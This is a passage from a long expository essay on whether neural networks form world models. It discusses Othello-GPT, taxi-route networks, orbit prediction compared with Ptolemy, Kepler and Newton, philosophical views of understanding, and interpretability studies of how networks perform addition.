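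Anyone who uses the mechanism criterion can miss a mechanism that is there. A researcher who had tried only the simple probe, and only to look for black and white pieces, might have reported that the network had no clear representation of the board, when it had one in terms she hadn't thought of.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves before it had finished computing the position, and this happened more often towards the end. By then most of the empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Yet changing the board representation late in the game still changed the moves as predicted, with 0.11 errors on average. The network seems to use the representation and some quicker cues at the same time.

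### A board made of small rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a research training programme in the summer of 2024, proposes that the network works out the board using many separate rules, each about a small part of it. One rule is that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is often right, and when it is wrong, other rules correct it in later layers. The researchers also found parts of the network that respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because nobody can play in a corner in the first few moves.

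This may disappoint people who think that understanding requires a single general principle, but several readers of the report doubted that a network of this kind could do much better. Working out a position move by move can take up to 60 steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also can't reuse the finished board from one move as the starting point for the next. One reader pointed out that even an ordinary program for checking legal moves runs on a processor as a long series of local checks. If those checks all happened at once, an observer might see no system in them.

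This seems right, and it weakens the contrast between a map and a collection of rules. Levesque's Book B also adds numbers by looking up one pair of digits at a time. It matters more whether the rules together give the right board in positions the network has never seen. The interventions suggest that Othello-GPT's picture of the board works in such positions. The local rules may still explain why it makes mistakes at all, since a short program that followed the rules of Othello would make none.

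Later work supports this mixed picture. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that many of the network's units follow short logical rules, and that interfering with those units predictably changes its moves. It also reports that other parts of the computation are spread out and don't reduce to such rules. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game. All seven developed similar internal features for the board, so the result isn't peculiar to one network.

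Vafa and colleagues' tests of Othello-GPT gave much the same result as the probes did. The version trained on random games scored 98 percent on compression, 99 percent on distinction precision and 100 percent on distinction recall, and at least 96 percent of its games stayed legal however many moves the researchers replaced. The version trained on expert games scored 0 percent on compression, and only 5 percent of its games stayed legal when each move had a 10 percent chance of being replaced by another legal one. Vafa and colleagues exaggerate when they say the two versions perform similarly on older tests, because Li and colleagues had already found more illegal moves and a less accurate board in the version trained on expert games.

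### A second look at the taxi network

Two years after the taxi study, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for the taxi's position in the random-walk network's internal activity, as others had looked for the board state in Othello-GPT. For each intersection, they averaged the activity over many rides that passed through it and subtracted the average for all intersections. By comparing the network's activity with the resulting signatures, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of the intersections they tested.

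In each of 200 further trials, the taxi was one turn away from its destination. They replaced the signature of its actual intersection with that of another intersection, from which a different turn would reach the same destination. The network produced the correct turn for the substituted intersection in 93 percent of trials. It never did so without the change, and did so in only 8 percent of trials when they used the signature of a random intersection.

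The researchers also looked for the streets in the network. When they gave it an intersection's signature followed by a turn, the correct next intersection's signature grew most for 77 percent of streets and was among the top five for 93 percent. The network also had a signal that, like a compass, pointed towards the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

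According to Beckmann and colleagues, the errors behind the strange map implied by the network's routes usually happened because it lost track of where it was. The network stores more than 4,500 signatures in a space too small to keep them from overlapping. When the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection gets weaker, and the signature of a wrong intersection can replace it. Vafa and colleagues' map-drawing test produced many long rides. Half of them began at least 32 turns from the destination, while training rides typically began about nine turns away.

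The overlap does less harm than one might expect, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar signatures. In the small town, a network organised like this would be more likely to confuse C with F than with E, and if it did, its next turn would still be legal. By the time the difference between C and F mattered, the network might have recovered its position from its record of the last few intersections.

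If the network made errors because it lost track of its location, strengthening the correct signature after every move should have reduced them. When Beckmann and colleagues did this, the share of rides with no illegal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, success on rides with forced detours from 63 to 72 percent, and the compression score from 52 to 69 percent.

In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the network correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. In those 94, the errors came later, on the way to the destination. When the researchers moved the destination further away and left the two routes unchanged, the score fell from 98 to 17 percent. So a low score on this test doesn't show that a network treats one place as two, which the test was meant to detect.

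There is strong evidence that the random-walk network has a good map and uses it. It is less clear that losing its place explains all its failures, since it still failed nearly a third of the compression tests even with constant reminders. Queloz and Beckmann also defend a version of the mechanism criterion, and the result favors their view, so independent replication would be useful. But they report enough detail, and their interventions have suitable controls.

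The original conclusion still seems correct for the other two networks. The same method reliably identified only 13 percent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17 percent in the one trained on noisy routes. Vafa and colleagues' probe had been right more than 90 percent of the time for both. One possible reason for the gap is that rides pass through busy intersections far more often than quiet ones, so a probe can do well on average while doing badly at most intersections. Both networks also failed almost every ride with frequent forced detours.

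The random-walk network is like a tourist who has an accurate map but loses her place on it. She will take wrong turns, and a map drawn from her wanderings would give a very odd picture of the city. But if a passer-by shows her where she is on her map, she can go on correctly. The driver who has memorised a few thousand journeys can't be helped this way, having no map, but might well do better than the tourist on ordinary rides.

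### Better maps and other tests

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh and colleagues tried to train networks that keep better track of their location. They used a narrower network, with 88 million parameters compared with 1.5 billion in the large one, and found that extra layers helped a great deal but extra width hardly helped. They also trained it to predict its own next internal state along with the next turn. When Beckmann and colleagues tested networks of this shape, a probe could recover where a street led in 95 percent of cases with the extra training and 82 percent without it. Both narrow networks also handled detours better than the large one, mainly because they lost track of their location less often.

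*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes networks trained on shortest routes to predict several turns at once. They became better at treating two routes to the same place alike, but slightly worse at telling different places apart. This is a natural risk because the easiest way to pass the compression test is to treat every place as the same. A further change to the training reduced the problem.

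The tests themselves are also open to doubt. A network fails the compression test if it gives a turn a probability of 1.1 percent after one route and 0.9 percent after another, although the two figures are nearly equal. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds and rules, but *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises the reliance on thresholds and instead looks for sequences of legal moves that lead a model to make an illegal move. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that researchers have no agreed standard for deciding whether a system has a world model, and that different tests can give different answers. The random-walk network, for example, passes the distinction test, fails half of the compression tests, and has an accurate map inside.

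### Do a model's mistakes agree with one another?

Looking for a map is much harder in a language model that people use every day, because nobody has a complete list of the things it ought to represent. One alternative is to check whether its mistakes are consistent with each other. If someone's mental map puts Chicago 200 miles too far east, she will underestimate its distance from New York and overestimate its distance from Denver. Someone who is only guessing has no reason to make mistakes that are consistent in this way.

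In *Muddles about models*, Marcus quotes a suggestion from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had used probes to read the locations of cities from a language model, and their map put a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. Davis asked whether the model would use those wrong positions when asked how far one of those cities was from another city. He was willing to bet at very long odds that it wouldn't. This was only a prediction, but the experiment is the right one to propose because it would show whether the model's answers depend on the map the probes found.

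In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein measured how consistent GPT-4o's mistakes are. The model made the same mistakes when they reworded a question or translated it into another language. But when they used substantially different prompts that relied on the same information, its mistakes were often inconsistent. They suggest that its answers may not reflect a single world model.

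The mistakes persisted after translation, so they probably come from something more stable than the particular words in the question. But a model that has stored a wrong answer to one type of question will also repeat it in French, so this kind of consistency doesn't require a map. The disagreement between the model's answers to different types of question is better evidence about whether it has a map, and it counts against a single map that the model uses for everything.

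Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues settled the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave it two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether further clues were consistent with each set. Its answers matched for all the further clues in only 21 percent of cases. None of the eight models they tested did better than 53 percent.

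Later models have this problem too. *Position* (2026) argues that even the largest models change their behaviour with the way a user frames a question, and that developers rarely notice because they usually train and judge each answer separately. Training models to agree with themselves may not make them right, because consistent answers can still be false, like those of the clock that stopped at eight. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes methods for making a model's answers on simple tasks agree with one another, but acknowledges that its researchers had not found an effective way to make them both consistent and true.

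### How accurate does a map have to be?

People's mental maps are distorted too. New Yorkers talk as if Manhattan's avenues ran north and south, although they lean about 29 degrees to the east. Many people who know the United States well would guess that Reno, in Nevada, is east of San Diego, because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is further west. Nobody concludes from mistakes like these that people have no understanding of where things are.

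Some distortions in a map do no harm because they don't affect the answers people need from it. The standard London Underground map gets most distances wrong but correctly shows which stations are connected, so passengers can rely on it to change trains. It is a poor guide for deciding whether to walk. The New Yorker's tilted avenues are also harmless because she will still take the correct turn. Imaginary streets between distant intersections are much worse, because anyone who follows them will try to drive where there is no road.

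*Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (2025) claims that people normally get around the limits of a single world model by having several, each consistent in itself, though they may conflict with one another. An engineer might treat a beam as perfectly rigid when she calculates the forces on a bridge, and as flexible when she calculates how far it will sag. This makes Wolfram and Schein's finding harder to interpret, because GPT-4o might also be using different models for different kinds of question. The engineer, however, knows when to use each model and can explain why they differ. If a language model switches between conflicting answers without such a reason, its user can't tell which to believe.

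Vafa and colleagues' standard is too strict as a test of whether a system understands a city at all. A single wrong turn among 30 long continuations is enough to fail the compression test. Nobody seems to have given the test to people, and it would be hard to do so fairly. The networks received only a list of turns, with no street signs or landmarks. A blindfolded New York taxi driver listening to a list of 60 turns might easily lose count of the blocks and name a street that wasn't there.

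She would still do far better than the shortest-route network after one detour, though. She would also discover her mistake as soon as she reached the corner and saw no street to turn into. The networks could not detect such a mistake, because nothing in the list of turns indicated that a turn they had just chosen was impossible. A driver who can correct her mistakes as she goes can manage with a rather inaccurate map, but a system that has to plan a whole route in advance needs a much better one.

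## Planetary orbits: good predictions from a wrong theory

For about 1,400 years, astronomers used a theory that was wrong about how the planets move but predicted their positions in the sky fairly well. Claudius Ptolemy set it out around AD 150 in the *Almagest*. He placed the Earth at rest, with the Sun, Moon and planets moving around it.

### Circles upon circles

Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but about every two years it stops, moves backwards for some weeks and then turns east again. Ptolemy explained this with two circles. In his model, Mars moves round a small circle, the epicycle, while the centre of the epicycle moves round a large one, the deferent. When Mars is on the side of the epicycle nearest the Earth, its backward motion round the small circle outweighs the forward motion of the epicycle's centre, so it appears to go backwards.

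This works because the real motions add up in the same way:

(Earth to Mars) = (Sun to Mars) + (Earth to Sun)

For Mars, Ptolemy's large circle corresponds to the planet's orbit around the Sun, and the epicycle to the Earth's orbit. Combining the two motions gives the same position for Mars relative to the Earth whether we treat the Earth or the Sun as stationary.

Planets also speed up and slow down. Ptolemy allowed for this by putting the Earth slightly to one side of the deferent's centre. An equal distance away on the other side he placed a point, the equant, from which the epicycle's centre would seem to move at a steady rate. Mars really follows an ellipse around the Sun. If e is the ellipse's eccentricity, which measures how far it departs from a circle, the largest error in the part of the calculation that the large circle handles is roughly

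e² / 4 radians

For Mars, e is 0.093, so the error is about 7.5 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), or a quarter of the width of the full Moon. The error can look about three times as large from the Earth when Mars is close.

Whether that counts as accurate depends on how much error is allowed. With a tolerance of 10 arcminutes, about the precision of Ptolemy's own observations, this part of the theory is always right. With a tolerance of 2 arcminutes, about the precision Tycho Brahe reached in the late sixteenth century, it is right only about 17 percent of the time. Johannes Kepler gave up circular orbits because a model of this kind disagreed with Tycho's observations of Mars by 8 arcminutes.

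In practice the predictions were worse, because small errors in Ptolemy's numbers grew over the centuries. In 1563 Tycho found that tables in Ptolemy's tradition were a month off in predicting when Jupiter would pass Saturn. Tables based on Copernicus's theory, which put the Sun near the centre, were only days off that time, but they were not much better overall. Comparing the tables' accuracy would have given astronomers little reason to prefer Copernicus's theory, even though it was right that the Earth and other planets orbit the Sun.

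### Questions the theory could not answer

Ptolemy's theory predicted the Moon's distance much less accurately than its direction. To get the direction right, he had to bring the Moon nearly twice as close to the Earth at some times as at others. It should then look nearly twice as wide when it is closest, but anyone can see that it doesn't. An examiner who asked only about directions would never have discovered this error.

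Ptolemy's theory gives no answer at all to some other questions. If the Sun's mass suddenly doubled, Isaac Newton's laws imply that the Earth's orbit would become a long ellipse, reaching in to a third of its present distance from the Sun, and that the year would shrink to about 141 days. Neither Ptolemy's theory nor Kepler's account of elliptical orbits includes mass, so an astronomer who knew both perfectly could not begin the calculation.

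Newton's law also covers things that Ptolemy had no reason to compare. It gives the gravitational force between two bodies as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone at the surface, so its acceleration towards the Earth should be 60², or 3,600, times smaller. A stone falls 4.9 metres in its first second. The Moon should need a whole minute to fall that far from the straight line it would otherwise follow, and it does.

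A Ptolemaic astronomer understood something about the planets. She could explain why Mars is brightest when it goes backwards (it is then nearest the Earth), and she could work out what a larger epicycle would do. Someone who only looked up positions in her tables could do neither, although both would give the same answers about where Mars was. But she would also have noticed that for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the line from the centre of the epicycle to the planet stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun. Her theory did not explain this. A theory in which the Earth moves does, because all three epicycles reflect the Earth's own orbit.

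In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, Roitblat (2024) argues that a scientific law summarises how observations are related without explaining why. His example is electrical resistance, which physicists define as the ratio of voltage to current and therefore cannot use to explain that ratio. Kepler's ellipses fit this description well. Newton's law of gravity also fits it, because Newton did not know why masses attract each other, so the difference between summarising and explaining seems to be one of degree.

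### Must understanding be true?

Jonathan Kvanvig thinks a person can understand something by luck, but he requires their central beliefs about it to be true. He allows a few peripheral errors, so a historian can get the date of one raid wrong and still understand why the Comanches dominated the southern plains. On this view, the Ptolemaic astronomer understood Ptolemy's theory but not the planets, because she was wrong about what they orbit.

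The philosophers Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt think that people can understand the world through false theories and models. The usual example is the ideal gas law,

pV = nRT

which relates a gas's pressure p, volume V, amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. Physicists derive it by supposing that molecules take up no room and don't attract one another. Both suppositions are false, yet for the air in a room the law is right to within 0.1 percent. The model also makes it easy to see why halving the volume doubles the pressure: the molecules hit the walls twice as often. For Elgin, a falsehood like this can help people understand when it brings out something that real gases share with the model and the differences don't matter for the purpose. De Regt emphasises whether scientists can use a theory, which includes seeing roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation.

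A defender of Kvanvig can reply that chemists believe only that the gas behaves almost as if its molecules had no size, which is true. They also know when this will stop being true. At 1,000 atmospheres, for instance, nitrogen takes up about twice the volume the law predicts.

That answer works for gases, but it doesn't help with Newton, who believed his theory was true. Newton's theory leaves a small part of the drift in Mercury's orbit unexplained, 43 arcseconds (about 0.012 degrees) per century. Einstein's general relativity accounts for it, and replaces Newton's force with the curvature of space and time. If understanding required central claims to be strictly true, Newton would not have understood the planets, which is hard to accept. A defender of Kvanvig could require only that the claims be nearly true. But she would then have to say how near is near enough, and for what purpose,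 which is Elgin's original question.

Suppose a system is right 95 percent of the time. On Kvanvig's view, it doesn't understand its subject if the central claims of the model behind its answers are false, and a system with a true model might understand more despite a lower score. On Elgin's and de Regt's views, a system can understand its subject even if its model is false, but the model must be useful for more than reproducing recorded answers. A table of planetary positions would therefore not be enough.

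### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the laws that explain them, as Newton did. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. On new systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planets didn't move. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

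To find out what these predictions were based on, the researchers examined how the network extrapolated from a little new information. Infinitely many rules fit any handful of data points, so a system that extrapolates from them has to favour some rules over others. Researchers call this tendency its inductive bias. A physicist who learns the gravitational force at three points on an orbit will use Newton's law to work out the rest, while someone who doesn't know the law will use some other method.

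The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a theory and list the quantities that matter in it, which for Newton are masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent a task in which the answer depends only on those quantities, and train a copy of the network a little further on 100 examples.
3. Record the copy's answers for orbits that were not among the examples.
4. Repeat this for 100 invented tasks.
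5. Check whether orbits with similar masses, positions and velocities received similar answers, and compare the results with those of a simple program that receives the true quantities directly.

The network did badly. It gave similar answers for orbits that were very different in Newton's terms, and different answers for orbits that were nearly the same.

The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force itself. They gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they trained it on 9,000 systems and had it predict only the strength of the force. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions, and ran this search on five samples of 1,000 predictions.

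| Sample | Formula fitted to the network's answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these looks like Newton's law. Three of them don't contain the distance r, so they would give a planet the same force everywhere on its orbit. The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to the answers of a program that had received the true quantities.

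Vafa and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one network's answers on one set of test systems, and a search for formulas can easily give five different results when the answers are noisy and no simple formula fits them. The experiment supports a weaker but still important conclusion, that the network did not extrapolate by Newton's law.

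The researchers largely dealt with the objection that the task was impossible. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but you can learn almost nothing about that mass from its path, for the same reason that heavy and light stones fall together. In the larger test, they therefore included two true values from each test orbit in the training data, and in the solar system test they rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths give more information about those masses. The search then gave m₁/eʳ, which at least gets weaker with distance but is still the wrong law.

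### Language models on the same task

Language models have an advantage over this network because their training text includes physics books. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 points in time and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the other 440 values. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the Sun, but not that the values to predict were forces. The models' answers for five solar systems were mostly poor.

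Anyone who recognised the numbers as gravitational forces could have worked out the one unknown constant from a single example and calculated the other values from the distances. So these models seem to have failed to use a law they could certainly have stated if asked, much as GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme but not complete one. However, the test was small, and Vafa and colleagues could not train these models further in the way they had trained their own network. The models also date from 2025, so the result doesn't show what current ones would do.

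### What the test measures

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa explains that Kepler's and Newton's models worked equally well on one task, and that Newton's ideas also carried over to new tasks. This distinction is reasonable, but it means Kepler would have failed the force test too. He understood a good deal about planetary motion, so failing the test can't show that a system understands nothing about orbits.

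A defender of the accuracy criterion can similarly argue that the network's domain was the positions of planets, which it predicted very well, and that questions about force belong to a larger domain, which it doesn't understand. She can accept the whole experiment on these terms, because the researchers judged the network only by its answers and never looked inside it.

The scores don't always reflect what a network has learned. For Othello, Vafa and colleagues measured how often a network gave the same answer for two sequences of moves that led to the same board, and how often it gave different answers for different boards, with 1 as a perfect score on each. A network trained on the game scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a network of the same design with random settings scored 0.71 and 0.84. After both were trained further to report which colour had more discs, the first was right 96 percent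 of the time and the second 75 percent, so the first had clearly learned something useful about the board.

### Did the test destroy what it was looking for?

Two replies appeared in 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that the further training overwrote physics that the network had already learned. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network's settings unchanged, and trained a simple probe to read the force from its internal activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was only 0.45 when the same kind of probe used the planets' coordinates directly. After the further training, the network's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force.

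They trace part of the damage to the further training examples, in which the star always had the same mass. The network lost information about speed and distance and kept information about mass. This explanation applies less to Vafa and colleagues' larger test, where the stars had different masses.

Further training can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn how a supernova develops. When they used a probe to read the gas's energy from these networks, the average error was 140 percent. Fully retraining the networks on the energy task cut the error to 18 percent. A researcher who saw only the second figure might have concluded that the networks already understood supernovas before the retraining.

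This is a serious objection to the method, but it doesn't show that the orbit network had learned Newton's law. The probe's readings were wrong by about 25 percent on average, and the formula fitted to them contained 1/r² plus a leftover term, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. As with the one-layer Othello network, researchers would also need to intervene on the network to find out whether it used the information the probe found. And anyone who wants to adapt the network to new tasks will care that it loses this information as soon as they try.

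### Kepler's network and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network failed and attribute this to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each, so at the start of training it represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion symbols, it represented space only roughly. Without a reliable measure of a planet's distance from its star, the network had little chance of finding a law that depends on that distance.

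Liu and colleagues used ordinary numerical coordinates instead, and added random errors to the positions during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, probes could read the size and shape of the planet's ellipse from the network almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two, probes could read the force better than the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the 100-position network Keplerian and the two-position network Newtonian.

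The reason is fairly simple. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that receives only the current and previous positions has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that represented the force less well. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient. They expect the Newtonian network to predict more accurately in situations unlike its training data, but this is speculation.

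One reason to doubt this is that every orbit in the data had the same central mass, so neither network had to learn how mass affects an orbit. If the stars had different masses, you could calculate how fast a planet was moving from two positions, but not how strongly its star was pulling it. The Newtonian network would need at least a third position to calculate the pull.

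## Addition: finding out how the answer is produced

If understanding requires the right kind of internal process, addition should be one of the easiest subjects for identifying that process and checking whether a system has it. Everyone agrees that 36 + 59 is 95, and schools teach a method that works for numbers of any length. With orbits, by contrast, physicists can dispute how much of Newton's theory a network must contain before it understands them.

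### From memorising to calculating

Researchers often begin with addition on a dial, because it has a limited number of questions. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, so on a 12-hour dial 10 + 3 = 1. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network to add on a dial with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. On that dial 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network received pairs of symbols with the right answers but no rule for adding them, and nothing in the symbols showed which number came after which.

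There are 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on about 3,800 of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but continued to do badly on the others for thousands more passes through the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unfamiliar pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late jump "grokking", after Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

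Before the jump, the network was in effect a lookup table with 3,800 entries. It would have scored perfectly on a test of only those entries, both before and after the jump. If 95 percent of the test questions came from those entries, its accuracy would have risen by at most five percentage points, even though its way of finding the answers had changed completely.

The network had more than 200,000 adjustable settings, so it had plenty of room for a table. Weight decay, a penalty during training for large settings, pushed it towards another method. Storing thousands of separate answers incurs a larger penalty than using one method that produces them all. Nanda and colleagues found that the jump did not happen without this kind of pressure.

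### Adding by rotation

The method the network learned is easiest to follow on a 12-hour dial. Each hour is a 30-degree step clockwise from the top, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Adding the two angles gives 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30 degrees, so the hand ends at 1. Going past the top has the same effect as subtracting 12, so no separate subtraction is needed.

The network has no hand to turn, but it can represent a position by two numbers, the cosine of its angle (how far up the point is) and the sine (how far to the right). Two formulas from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum:

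cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 10 and 3 they give

cos = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

which is the position of 1 on the dial.

The network then gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the point it has calculated, and chooses the highest. The right answer scores 1. Unfortunately its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87, and on a dial with 113 numbers they would score 0.998. The network gets round this by using several dials that turn at different speeds and adding up the scores. Suppose a faster dial turns 150 degrees for each hour instead of 30:

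| Possible answer to 10 + 3 | Slow dial | Fast dial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 or 12 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The right answer leads the next-best answer by only 0.13 with the slow dial alone, but by 1 with both dials together. The real network used five dials. On the fastest, one step turns the hand about 166 degrees, so neighbouring numbers are almost opposite each other.

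Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. A formula with five dials explained 95 percent of the variation in the scores the network gave to possible answers. When they removed the five corresponding frequencies from the network, it did no better than guessing. It did slightly better than before when they removed all the other frequencies instead, so it didn't need them.

They also tracked the method as it developed by measuring how well the network would do with only its dials and how well it would do without them. The dials improved steadily long before the test score jumped, which happened while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. So for part of its training the network contained a largely correct method and still failed most of the test. The models that couldn't balance parentheses were in the same position. If a mechanism criterion required only that the right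 process be present, the network would have met it too early. It would not have met Queloz and Beckmann's version, because the sound parts did not yet control the output.

### The same sums by another method

The rotation method has been found in more than one network design. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in a network that reads its input one symbol at a time, and reports that changing the relevant frequencies affected the network's accuracy. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which networks of different designs used very different numbers of frequencies, and changing the training settings could produce different circuits.

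Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add on a dial with 59 numbers and found two quite different methods. A network of the standard design added by rotation, which they call the Clock method. Rotation requires multiplying one input by another, which the standard network can do with its adjustable attention. Another network lacked adjustable attention and used a method they call the Pizza.

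The Pizza method also begins by placing the numbers round a dial. It then takes the point halfway between them. For 10 and 3 on a 12-hour dial, this point is a little above the centre, in the direction of half past twelve. The halfway points for 11 and 2, 12 and 1, 4 and 9, 5 and 8, and 6 and 7 all lie on the same straight line through the centre, and all these pairs add up to 1. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only needs to work out which line the halfway point is on. (The lines cut the dial into slices, hence the name.)

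This method has a weakness that rotation doesn't have. The numbers 9 and 3 are opposite each other on the dial, and so are 10 and 4. Both pairs therefore have the same halfway point, the centre, although 9 + 3 is 12 and 10 + 4 is 2. A dial with 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but it has many near ones. Using several dials reduces the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network only one dial, it got 32.8 percent of sums right. With three dials it got 91.4 percent, while the Clock network got 100 percent.

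Both networks learn to add, so an examiner who saw only their answers would have no reason to suspect that they add differently. She could find out without examining their internal calculations if she could see the score each network gave its answer. Only the Pizza network's score for a right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the dial. It is hard to say whether seeing the scores counts as looking at the output or looking inside, since a user normally gets only the answer.

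Zhong and colleagues also compared formulas for the two methods with the Pizza network's scores, using one dial at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation. The Clock formula explained about 75 percent, even though the network wasn't using that method. A researcher who had considered only rotation might have taken that 75 percent as good evidence that the network used it.

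### Number spirals in language models

Language models, which learn arithmetic from ordinary text, are very different from networks that only add on a dial. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three fairly small language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 percent right, GPT-J 80.5 percent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent.

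All three models represented a number in much the same way, by its position along a line and its positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. To add 36 and 59, a model could add their angles on each circle. On the circle of 10, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle of 100, the sum is at the position shared by 95 and 195, and the line rules out 195.

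To test whether the models used the spirals, the researchers gave a model a sum such as 20 + 59 and replaced its internal activity for 20 with its activity for 36, taken from the sum 36 + 59. They measured how much this raised the score of the new answer, 95. They then repeated the test with an artificial version of the activity, built only from a spiral. In GPT-J, at the layer where each worked best, the spiral had 86 percent of the effect of the real activity, compared with 37 percent for a smooth curve with the same number of adjustable terms. Removing the spiral from the network hurt its addition about as much as removing the whole representation of the number.

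The spiral explained less about other tasks. When GPT-J had to multiply a number by 1.5, the spiral had only 66 percent of the full effect, and a general-purpose summary of the activity did better. So the model's representation of a number includes something the spiral doesn't capture, even if addition mostly doesn't need it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock method, mainly because the models build a spiral for the sum before they answer. The spiral is good evidence that they add on circles, but weaker evidence for the Clock in particular, because the Pizza method also starts with circles and produces a point that represents the sum. GPT-J represents numbers much as Llama3.1-8B does but got nearly ten times as many sums wrong, so a sound way of representing numbers evidently doesn't guarantee good answers.

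### A collection of small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama models, and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each narrow down the answer, rather than a general method or memorised answers.

One example is 226 − 68 = 158. A single unit in Llama3-8B became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other units respond to patterns such as one of the input numbers being within a certain range. No single unit has to determine the answer. If one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided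 by 7, only 158 has its score raised by all three.

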